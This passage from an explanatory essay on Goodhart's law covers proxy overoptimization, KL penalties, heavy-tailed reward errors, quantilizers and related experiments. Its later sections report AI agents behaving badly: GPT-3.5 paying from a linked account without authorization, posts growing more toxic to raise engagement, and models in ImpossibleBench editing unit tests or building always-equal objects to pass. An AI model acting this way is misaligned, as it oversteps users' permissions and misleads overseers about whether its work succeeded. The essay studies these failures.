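Developers already use two methods that resemble this constraint. They often penalize a language model during reinforcement learning for moving too far from the original model. They also use *early stopping*, which lets an agent learn from its environment for only a limited time. Marklund and colleagues interpret both as limits on how much information the agent acquires about its environment. Early stopping might end the grid agent's training before the agent discovers that it can edit the simulator.

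For the closeness penalty, a standard result in information theory makes the interpretation precise. If the base distribution contains no information about the environment, the average divergence from it is an upper limit on how many bits about the environment the agent's choice of policy can reflect. This is a limit on the knowledge that the agent *uses*. It may know much more and be unable to act on it. (The application to the agent's knowledge is an inference.)

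There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on such limits:

- Theorem 3 shows that a good combination of proxy and pressure exists, but not how to find one. As with the recommender, the proxy score in the table gives no warning of the fall.
- The proxy in the proof is a noisy copy of true utility. If a proxy's errors systematically favor bad policies, even slight pressure can do harm.
- The base policy in the model knows nothing. A language model's starting point has already learned from a large share of the world's writing, so staying close to it doesn't keep a system ignorant.
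- Twenty bits can be enough to open a safe, so a small allowance of information still leaves room for a short but dangerous discovery. A closeness penalty can also fail when a proxy makes rare but enormous errors.

The first of these comes directly from the theorem and the table, and the rest are inferences. Marklund and colleagues add that an agent with limited capabilities also produces less value.

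### Asking along the way

They would therefore prefer a safeguard that doesn't sacrifice capability. Their candidate is *online preference learning*, in which the agent keeps updating its proxy as it works. Van Roy (2025) explains the idea in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, using the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The story could have ended well if the genie had realized it might have misunderstood and asked, "are you really sure? even food?"

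The toy problem shows how much asking could save. A proxy supplied in advance needs at least 2.3 million bits for the agent to be safe half the time, because it has to cover a million piles. Once the agent knows its environment, only one pile matters. It can go through the outcomes in that pile and ask about each until someone confirms that one is safe. With 1% of outcomes safe, this takes 100 questions on average, and the agent then succeeds every time. Knowledge of the environment makes the designer's job easier here, because it tells the agent which questions to ask. (The calculation is an illustration.)

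This works only if people can judge an outcome from a description before it happens. The agent must describe its plans honestly and ask before it does anything irreversible. It must also treat the answers as evidence about its goal, because an agent that only maximized its score on its current proxy would have no reason to ask a question whose answer might lower that score.

An experiment at Google DeepMind gives some evidence that learning preferences online can be efficient. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained language models with nine billion parameters on choices between pairs of responses. The usual offline method collects all the choices before training, on responses from the starting model. The online method updates both the reward model and the language model after every batch of 64 prompts, so the feedback is always about the current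 model's responses.

The best version also selects which responses to compare. It writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and a set of 100 small networks estimates how likely a person is to prefer each one to each of the others. The system then requests a choice between the two responses for which the networks' estimates differ most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it did as well as the offline method with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to grow to a factor of 1,000 at a million choices, but this is an extrapolation from fitted curves.

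In these training runs, a larger reward model, rather than people, made the choices and evaluated the results. Other developers had trained that model on real human feedback. The systems wrote single responses and did not act in an environment. Asghari and colleagues list agents, whose actions have delayed consequences, as future work. They also report that earlier online methods collapsed after some training, and that their own method avoided this only after they added a small positive constant to each training signal.

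Better questions don't help if the system misinterprets the answers. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or dislike them and eat them for her health. A good assistant would cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

A common method of learning from choices can't distinguish these cases. It assumes that people compare only the rewards within the two sequences of events they see, but people also consider what each sequence will lead to. The learned reward function then rewards steps that are useful only as a means to something else. Van Roy describes an earlier experiment in which researchers used human choices to train an agent on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder to reach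 a key, but the agent climbed the ladder and stayed at the top.

Even a small error of this kind can be severe. Suppose an agent can reach a goal worth 100 about once every hundred steps, and just before each visit it must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state worth −1. If it does this repeatedly, it earns an average of 0.99 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function gives the intermediate state a 5 because people associate it with the goal. The full cycle then scores 1.05 per step, while staying in the intermediate state scores 5. The agent stays there forever and true utility averages −1, the worst possible result. (The numbers are an illustration of the paper's example.)

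Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their example, the common method leads to this result even with unlimited data that connects every state, so collecting more choices, online or otherwise, would not fix it. As a remedy, they discuss a different model of how people choose, which adds the future rewards a person anticipates to the rewards in the sequence so that the system can learn the two separately. They doubt that any method will separate them perfectly.

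People may also be unable to judge a capable agent's long, complicated plans. Van Roy suggests having AI systems help, for example by choosing between two plans and giving a short reason that a person can accept or reject, or by debating which plan is better. The grid's engineers would then have to rely partly on another AI system to notice that a plan to reduce outages would loosen the safety thresholds.

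## Choosing among more options when the proxy has rare large errors

Even with help from another AI system, the grid's engineers might misjudge a few of the agent's plans. The effect of these errors depends on how many plans the agent can compare. That number grows with the agent's knowledge of the grid, from a handful to perhaps thousands. We can therefore represent knowledge by n, the number of options the agent can score before it picks the one with the highest proxy score.

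### Inflated options and traps

Suppose the options' true values follow a standard normal distribution, so they average 0 and about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. The proxy scores 999 options in 1,000 exactly right. (The example is an illustration.) It could misjudge the remaining one in either of two ways:

- An *inflated option* is an ordinary option whose score is 10 points too high.
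- A *trap* scores 10 but is truly worth −5.

The table shows the expected true value of the option the agent picks.

| Options (n) | No errors | Some inflated options | Some traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 | −2.0 |
| 3,000 | 3.5 | 0.9 | −4.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.5 | −5.0 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 2.5 | −5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.2 | −5.0 |

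Inflated options delay improvement but don't prevent it. Adding 10 points to every inflated option doesn't change their order, so the agent still picks the best of them. With 3,000 options, it typically has only about three inflated ones to choose from. With a million, it has about a thousand, and the best of those is worth 3.2, the same as it would get from a thousand options with no errors. The agent therefore has to know of about a thousand times as many options to do as well as it would without the errors.

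With traps, true value peaks at about 1.9, when the agent has around 50 options, and then falls to −5 as the number of options grows. Finding more traps doesn't recover the loss, because all traps are equally bad. The agent would choose an ordinary option over a trap only if that option were truly worth more than 10, and it would need about 10²³ options to expect one of those.

Designers could easily miss either problem. Across randomly drawn options, the correlation between proxy and true value is 0.95 with inflated options and 0.89 with traps. An agent choosing among 100 options picks an excellent one nine times out of ten even when there are traps, so someone who watched a few of its choices would probably see only good ones.

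### How quickly large errors become rare

All the inflated options had the same error. When errors vary in size, the outcome depends on the *tail* of their distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition of a *heavy tail*, in which the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(tx) multiplied by that probability grows without limit for every t above 0. Financial returns have heavy tails, and normal distributions have light ones.

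To see why this matters, we can compare the two largest errors among 10,000 options. (These figures are an illustration too.)

- If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the two largest differ by about 0.25 on average, and the gap shrinks as n grows. True value can still decide which option wins.
- If the errors are exponential with an average of 1, the gap is 1 on average for any n.
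- If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², the largest error averages 177 and the next 89, and the gap keeps growing. The option with the largest error nearly always wins, and its true value is that of an option picked at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out several such cases. In their model, the proxy is the goal plus an error that is usually independent of the goal. They keep only the options in the top fraction α by proxy score and let α approach zero. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if the correlation between proxy and goal among these options falls to about zero, and *strong* if it becomes negative.

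When both the goal and the error are normally distributed, the correlation falls to zero extremely slowly, and the goal keeps improving as the agent becomes more selective. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, the goal improves and then levels off. For instance, if all goal values between 0 and 1 are equally likely and the average error is 0.1, the goal levels off at about 0.90.

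The law becomes strong when the goal is limited in this way and the error follows a power law, like the 1/x² example. As the agent chooses among more options, the goal first improves, then falls back toward the average of unselected options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain that the correlation turns negative because power-law errors that exceed a large value x do so by an average amount proportional to x. Suppose that amount is two-thirds of x and the agent considers only options that score at least 10. An option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10 to qualify, so its expected score if it qualifies is 16.7. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, so its expected score is 16.0, which is lower even though the option is better.

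If the goal also follows a power law, the effect of more optimization depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. If the goal does, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top options approaches 1, and the proxy becomes a better guide as optimization increases. The correlation turns negative if the error has the heavier tail, but this can require a great deal of optimization. In one calculation, where the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's, the harm begins only when the agent selects about the top one in four million options.

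The case with a limited goal gives a rule of thumb that selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the goal before selection. At a correlation of 0.9, this threshold is nearly half of all options, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is much too strict for normally distributed errors, which never make selection counterproductive. But when the tail of the error distribution is unknown, a high correlation doesn't guarantee that selecting a small fraction is safe.

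El-Mhamdi and Hoang couldn't solve the case of a limited goal with a log-normal error, whose tail is heavy but lighter than a power law. Their numerical results suggest that the goal improves, worsens, then improves again to a new high, though they warn that the calculations may be unreliable. If the second rise is real, it can't last. Kwa and colleagues prove that with an independent error of this type, the goal must eventually return to its average. (The comparison is an inference.)

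They also simulate a recommender system that learns a user's tastes from feedback while the user gets hooked on whatever the system has been showing. The proxy is the user's predicted satisfaction, but it underestimates how easily the user gets hooked. Among 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the system, the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.8. The best version by the goal is worth 56,539. The best version by the proxy has a proxy score of 61,099 but is worth only 986. This proxy is wrong because of a false belief about the user, not a wrong goal, so learning the truth about the user would repair it. (This is an inference.)

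### When errors favor bad options

Traps are so damaging because the proxy's error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme example in which the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every true value, but a heavier tail where the true value is lower. As selection on the proxy gets stricter, the expected true value falls without limit. Designers would miss this problem if they checked only the average and variance of the errors at each true value.

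Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and distinguish four outcomes of extreme selection:

- With *no Goodhart effect*, the proxy stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum.
- With a *benign* effect, the correlation falls to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- With a *weak* effect, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
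- With a *strong* effect, the goal falls to its minimum.

"Strong" therefore refers to a worse outcome here than in the 2024 paper. A case where the goal rises and then falls back to its average counts as weak here.

They first treat the goal G and the error as jointly normal, with any covariance between them. The expected goal, given a score above a high threshold m, is then approximately

m × (Var(G) + Cov) / (Var(G) + Var(error) + 2 Cov)

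They prove that the effect is benign whenever the goal varies more than the error. In the earlier example of regressional failure, the multiplier was 0.75, with variances of 3 for the goal and 1 for the error and no covariance between them. A covariance of 1 lowers the multiplier to 0.67, and a covariance of −1 raises it to 1. The negative covariance helps because the proxy then underrates good options, so an option must be very good to get a high score.

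However, the result fails without the condition on the variances. For example, applying the paper's formula to an invented goal variance of 1, error variance of 4 and covariance of −1.5 gives a multiplier of −0.25, so options that score 12 are worth about −3. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. This holds in the jointly normal case they analyze but not in general, because the error on a trap is never more than 15 points and traps are still ruinous.

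Kwa and colleagues give another counterexample. Suppose the proxy is exactly right except on mediocre options, those worth between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a variance of 4. The error averages zero for every true value. But the highest scores come mostly from mediocre options with lucky errors, so the true value of the top-scoring option stops improving as options are added. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It should be 1, because the best mediocre options need slightly less luck to score highly, but the counterexample still holds.

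In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, the goal is exponential with a minimum of zero, and heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest where the goal is lowest. The effect is strong. They find that the goal falls faster when the error's tail is *lighter*, which seems to contradict the earlier results. It does so only if we measure optimization by the score threshold. A lighter tail also makes a given threshold harder to pass, and in their formulas the two effects cancel. An agent that picks the top one in a thousand options ends with a goal value of about 0.001 however heavy the tail is. (This follows from their formulas but isn't in the paper.)

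### Why staying close to the base model may not help

Penalizing a model for moving away from its base model can help with some proxies, according to Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law. For language models, the penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplied by a constant β, and developers hope it will keep the model within the range where its reward is accurate. Kwa and colleagues ask when the penalty fails.

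They prove that if the base model's reward has a heavy tail, then for any reward, however high, and any divergence, however small, some policy achieves a higher average reward with a smaller divergence. The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Choose a high threshold t. Under the base model, an answer scores above t with some tiny probability F(t).
2. Raise that probability to c/t, where c is any fixed number, by making all the answers above t more likely in the same proportion. Make all other answers slightly less likely.
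3. These rare answers now add at least c to the average reward, because each scores more than t.
4. For large t, the divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/F(t)).
5. With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) eventually grows more slowly than any multiple of t. The divergence therefore shrinks to zero as t grows, while the extra reward stays at c or more.

The next table shows this for c = 10. In the heavy-tailed case F(t) is 1/t³, and in the light-tailed case it is e^(−t). (The figures are an illustration.)

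| Threshold t | New chance of an answer above t | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.5 bits | 14.0 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.03 bits | 14.4 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0004 bits | 14.4 bits |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed model behaves like its base model 99.999% of the time, so the penalty is negligible, but it still gains 10 points of reward from one answer in 100,000. If true utility has a light tail, it hardly changes, because almost all the answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this result, an enormous reward with no gain in usefulness, "catastrophic Goodhart", although true utility doesn't collapse.

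If instead the error and true utility are independent, both have light tails, and true utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the best policy's true utility without limit.

The negative theorem shows only that bad policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed β would more likely increase both reward and divergence, so true utility could still rise. They worry more about developers who hold divergence at a fixed target. Suppose a model already gets most of its reward from rare answers with absurdly high scores. To gain more reward at the same divergence, it can make those answers more extreme and offset the added divergence by either producing them less often or letting its ordinary answers get worse. It would lose almost no reward by letting ordinary answers get worse, but a lot by producing the extreme ones less often.

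Limiting the reward to a fixed range would rule out catastrophic Goodhart but could introduce a new error. For example, if a stock-trading agent's reward stops falling once losses reach a certain size, the agent has no reason to avoid larger losses.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's rewards for the chat model's texts. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

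Random samples reveal little about extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best sequence they found scored only about 2.2, and the chat model was astronomically unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 and would require a divergence of about 19 bits.

This is modest evidence that catastrophic Goodhart wasn't a danger for these two models. Both were small, and no search could cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A light-tailed reward suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed. The tests provide no evidence about rewards that depend on what an agent achieves in the world, such as trading profits.

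A proxy can also be unsafe when its errors have light tails. Light-tailed, independent errors could not have caused the fall in true utility that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true utility, as they do with traps, though OpenAI's models might also have had heavier tails than the open models. They conclude that the divergence penalty can't fully explain why training on human feedback has worked so far.

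### Finding the turning point in advance

From the results on tails, *Take Goodhart Seriously* draws the stronger conclusion that "the Goodhart breakpoint cannot be located ex ante". Nobody can write down the true goal as a formula, so nobody can know the tail of the difference between that goal and the proxy. The paper considers the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default for general-purpose AI. It therefore calls for a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping training early or restricting model size.

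The theorems don't show that the strong form is the default, because they cover only a few families of distributions. But the claim about the turning point is partly right, because the agent can't detect a trap from its scores before it meets one, just as the junction agent didn't know about the crash.

Designers who can judge true value directly can do better. Suppose they check 3,000 randomly drawn options and find no traps. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about one option in 1,000 is a trap. An agent that chooses among 10 options drawn in the same way has at most about a 1% chance of meeting one. They haven't found the turning point, but they have found a number of options that is probably safe. (The calculation is an illustration.)

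This takes many checks, because the number needed grows in proportion to the number of options. For an agent that chooses among 10,000 options, the same assurance would take three million checks. The estimate also fails once the agent learns of a kind of option that wasn't in the sample.

### Quantilizers

An agent could also know about a million options without always choosing the one with the highest score. Jessica Taylor proposed such an agent, the *quantilizer*, in her 2016 workshop paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws an action at random from what remains. At q = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

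A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution. A quantilizer discards actions outside the top fraction and multiplies the probability of those inside it by 1/q. (It keeps only part of the probability of an action on the boundary.) So it never takes any action with probability above D(a)/q.
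2. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. The base distribution's expected harm is the sum of D(a) × c(a) over all actions.
3. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of its own probabilities times c(a). Each term is at most 1/q times the matching term for the base distribution, so the same is true of the total.

Suppose one action in 10,000 causes 50 units of harm and the rest cause none. The base distribution's expected harm is 0.005. A quantilizer with q = 1% has an expected harm of at most 0.005/0.01 = 0.5. It reaches this limit if the harmful action is in the proxy's top 1%, because it then takes that action one time in a hundred. A maximizer whose proxy ranks the action first would cause 50 units of harm every time.

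The bound doesn't depend on what the proxy is, which actions are harmful, or how much the agent knows. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee against every possible pattern of harm achieves a higher expected proxy score. The guarantee requires that no action become more than 1/q times as likely as before, and a method gains the most score within that limit by first raising the actions with the highest proxy scores to it.

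A divergence penalty limits only an average, so it can let a single action become vastly more likely. In the heavy-tailed example with a threshold of 10,000, the policy made some answers a billion times more likely with a divergence of only 0.03 bits. A 1% quantilizer could make them at most a hundred times more likely.

Picking the best of n random draws comes with a similar guarantee, because an action can win only if it is among the draws, and the chance of that is at most n × D(a). Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound as a 1% quantilizer. The danger in the first table came from letting n grow without limit. (This comparison is an inference.)

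### What the safety costs

We can apply quantilizers to the example with traps, taking the whole population of options as the base distribution. (The figures are an illustration.)

| Top fraction q | Chance of a trap | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.7 |
| 2% | 5% | 2.1 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.9 |
| 0.2% | 50% | −0.8 |
| 0.1% | 100% | −5.0 |

A quantilizer that knows a million options and uses q = 1% gets about 1.9 points, while a maximizer would get −5. If the proxy had no errors, the same quantilizer would get only 2.7 and a maximizer would get 4.9, so designers who use the quantilizer to protect against traps lose 2.2 points if there are none.

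They also have to choose q without seeing the last column. Demski and Garrabrant object that lowering q seems to improve performance while it increases risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In this example, lowering q from 10% to 2% helps, but lowering it further to 0.2% is disastrous.

Restricting the agent to familiar actions also limits what it can gain from new knowledge. Suppose the house program's base distribution consists of the heating schedules that ordinary families use. After reading the boiler manual, the program still wouldn't switch off frost protection, because no family does. But it also wouldn't switch to the cheaper night tariff unless some families already had. A quantilizer can't take an action with zero probability in its base distribution, and it will rarely take one with a tiny probability.

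### What the base distribution must be like

The guarantee only limits harm to a multiple of the base distribution's harm, so that harm must be small. Demski and Garrabrant ask where such a trusted distribution would come from. Copying human behavior isn't always enough, because ordinary actions may have large good and bad effects that cancel out. Suppose half of an investor's usual trades gain 100 and half lose 98. The average trade gains 1, but the average harm, counting only losses, is 49. If a misleading proxy ranks the losing trades highest, a quantilizer with q = 50% picks only those and loses 98 every time. The bound offers no protection here, because it allows an expected harm of 49/0.5 = 98.

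*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states this condition precisely. In its model, true reward is the proxy plus a hidden part whose average over a set of human demonstrations is at least −k. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's true reward is at least its proxy score minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee. If it can be arbitrarily good but there is a limit to how bad it can be, either pure imitation or pure maximization has the best guarantee.

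When only the reward signal is faulty, one can instead assume a limit on how many states have false rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent in this situation. In an invented example, 100 states appear to be worth at least 0.9, and at most five of those rewards are false. An agent that chooses among these states at random gets at least 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, on average, while a maximizer might settle in one of the five false states and get no true reward. The bounds get weaker when high-reward states are rare, or when the agent has to spend much of its time traveling between them.

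Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. Suppose an agent enters a twenty-digit binary code, and its base distribution is a fair coin flip for each digit. The chance of entering any one code is about one in a million. If the agent quantilizes each digit separately with q = 50%, it can pick the digit it prefers every time, and so enter any code it likes with certainty. No digit became more than twice as likely, but the whole code became a million times more likely. Treating the whole code as one action restores the bound, but then 50% covers all twenty digits together and the agent has almost no control over any of them. (The example is an illustration.)

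The forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to long sequences of decisions by assuming that the costs of separate decisions are independent. Its algorithm finds the right policy about as easily as ordinary optimization would. However, the assumption excludes cases like the code, where no single digit does any harm.

A quantilizer may also stop using quantilization when it improves itself or builds another agent because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, it has no special reason to keep the same method. MIRI's reply to a similar worry is that handing a decision to a maximizer may be so unusual in the base distribution that a quantilizer would rarely do it.

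Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley, but the proxy rewarded it for being farther to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, a player could run up the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores.

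In all three environments, the maximizers exploited the flaw and got less true reward than the quantilizers. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 1% did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two environments. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, not to hopping, where the method worked best. The quantilizers learned from only a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations and could only approximate the behavior they were supposed to copy.

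## Experiments with more capable agents and unchanged proxies

Carey compared several ways of pursuing a flawed proxy. Other researchers have kept the proxy fixed and changed the agent by making it larger, training it longer, letting it search more, or giving it more information. Few of their experiments change only what the agent knows, so we need to check which kind of capability varied in each one.

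### Agents trained on the wrong reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained reinforcement-learning agents on faulty reward functions. They varied the size of the model, how finely it could adjust its actions, how noisy its observations were, and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. In some settings, as Gao and colleagues also note, the agent's behavior changed qualitatively once its capability passed a threshold, and true reward fell sharply.

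Finer control over actions gives an agent more options, much as motorized shutters would for the house program. Model size and training time mix knowledge with search ability. Observation noise comes closest to world knowledge, because an agent with clearer observations knows more while its goal and size stay the same. But what it knows more about is its current situation. The boiler manual told the house program what an unfamiliar action would do, and a more accurate thermometer wouldn't have told it that. (The comparison is an inference.)

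The abrupt shifts alone don't show whether the failures were extremal, since the lever agent also changed its behavior suddenly although nothing about the levers had changed.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as optimization increases. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of its labels and used these as the proxies.

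They optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was best-of-n, where the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favorite. The other was reinforcement learning. They measured how far the model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Two formulas fit the results:

true reward with best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)

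true reward with reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors use them up. According to the first formula, true reward is back at its starting level at twice the distance of its peak. According to the second, this happens at about 2.7 times that distance. The next table applies the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and two values of β. (These coefficients are invented.)

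| Answers compared (n) | Distance (d) | True reward, β = 0.2 | True reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 1.22 | 2.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 | 2.30 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 4.44 | 0.50 | 2.47 |

With the worse proxy, true reward peaks at about 1,400 answers and then declines slowly. With the better proxy, it is still rising at a billion answers. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

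The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted results for up to 60,000, so it does more than fit the data used to choose it. However, it describes only one setup, in which the proxy and the stand-in for human judgment are reward models from the same family. The two models may share errors that real people would notice.

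The experiments varied search in one case and training in the other. Sampling a thousand answers instead of ten taught the language model nothing new about the world. Gao and colleagues judge the decline to be mostly extremal. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so divergence can't serve as a common scale of optimization power across methods. Penalizing divergence only made the model stop sooner, without improving the true reward available at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

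They also estimate how much updating the proxy would increase true reward. Suppose developers cover the same total distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model before each. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, true reward rises by β × d × ln k. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 5, for example, four stages would raise it from 1.8 to 4.6. These gains are predicted from the fitted curve, and the formula must fail for very large k.

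### A larger model that did no more damage

Gao and colleagues also optimized language models of two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same proxy. Contrary to their expectation, the larger model did not overoptimize substantially faster. It started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimization, but true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both models, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. A second comparison with a much larger reward model gave similar results.

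This counts against the simple claim that a more knowledgeable agent does more harm with the same proxy. A model with five times as many parameters almost certainly knows more, but the extra knowledge improved the starting point without making the fall worse. The researchers suggest this may be because a larger model is just better at imitating the human answers it first learned from.

However, the experiment is a weak test of the argument about reach. The models wrote single answers and the proxy scored the text, so there was nothing like the boiler menu to find or unlock. Either model could in principle produce any sequence of words, so we can infer that knowledge could change which answers were likely but not which were possible. Two model sizes are also too few to establish a trend, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

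### Learning from feedback after training

A language model can learn about its surroundings after training, without any change to its parameters or instructions. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, describes experiments on this with models from 2024 and earlier. Over a series of steps, an agent gets better at its stated goal but also causes more harmful side effects, which Pan calls *in-context reward hacking*.

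In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote Twitter posts to maximize engagement. After each attempt, it received feedback on how engaging the post was, then tried again. Over repeated rounds, the posts became more engaging and more toxic. In a run with the older GPT-3.5, a post about British prime minister Liz Truss's resignation began as a plain news item and ended by calling her a "Lamented Loser". Explicitly telling GPT-4 to avoid toxic language didn't prevent the increase in toxicity. Across three Claude 3 models, the increase was greater in the larger ones.

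The other main experiment used simulated software tools. In one run, GPT-3.5 had to send $332 to John, but the account held too little money. It tried to add funds and got another error. It then retrieved a list of the user's linked accounts, found a second one, and paid John from that without authorization. Across the test cases, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took more unsafe actions the more errors they tried to get around.

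The list of accounts closely matches the argument about world knowledge. The agent's goal and abilities were the same before and after it saw the list, but only afterwards could it pay from the second account. The Twitter experiment is harder to interpret. Each round gave the model new information about what people find engaging, but also another attempt, and Pan describes each cycle of feedback as an extra step of computation on the goal. To separate knowledge from search, we would need a comparison in which the model gets just as many attempts but uninformative feedback. (This is an inference.)

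Both failures look like the one in the recommender example, where the goal omitted some attributes. The stated goals didn't mention toxicity or permission, and the agents scored better by being more toxic or acting without permission. Neither agent had to reach an extreme state where the usual relationship between the proxy and the true goal broke down.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

When an agent does well on an ordinary test, it can be hard to tell whether it did the work or found a trick. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this ambiguity by making honest success impossible. They took two collections of coding problems and altered the unit tests, the short programs that check whether code works, so that they contradicted the written task. For instance, a test might require a function that identifies prime numbers to report that 7 isn't prime. The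 instructions told the models to follow the task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test, so any model that passed had cheated.

On 349 problems adapted from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. With contradictory tests, o3 cheated 49% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time. Cheating was much rarer on shorter, self-contained problems, where GPT-5 cheated 2.9% of the time when one expected value was wrong.

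Some models simply edited the tests, while others were more inventive. In one problem, a value had to equal two different strings at once, so GPT-5 wrote a new type of object that counts as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter to a function so it would give a different answer the second time a test called it. These are mostly causal failures in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, but within the Claude family, they found that Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Sonnet 3.7.

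The cheating rate also depends on both willingness to cheat and skill at it. A model that tries to cheat and fails counts as honest, so I infer that a stronger model could have a higher rate without being any more willing. Zhong and colleagues also found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier problems, which fits this explanation. They suggest that on hard problems an agent may need more time to understand the code and the task, even if it only wants a shortcut. If so, the models may have lacked the knowledge they needed to cheat.

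The instructions also affected how often the models cheated. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the software problems, giving the models a way to report an impossible task and stop lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. A model's world knowledge is the same under either prompt, so what an agent does with a loophole depends heavily on how people state the task.

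### Changing what an agent can see

Zhong and colleagues also come close to a direct test of knowledge. They ran the same problems with three levels of access to the unit tests:

- With full access, the agent could read and edit the tests.
- With read-only access, it could read them but couldn't change how they scored its work.
- With hidden tests, it could do neither.

Read-only access and hidden tests differ mainly in what the agent knows. When the tests were hidden, successful cheating fell to almost zero. With read-only access, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated much less than with full access, because it had relied on editing the tests, but other tricks were still possible.

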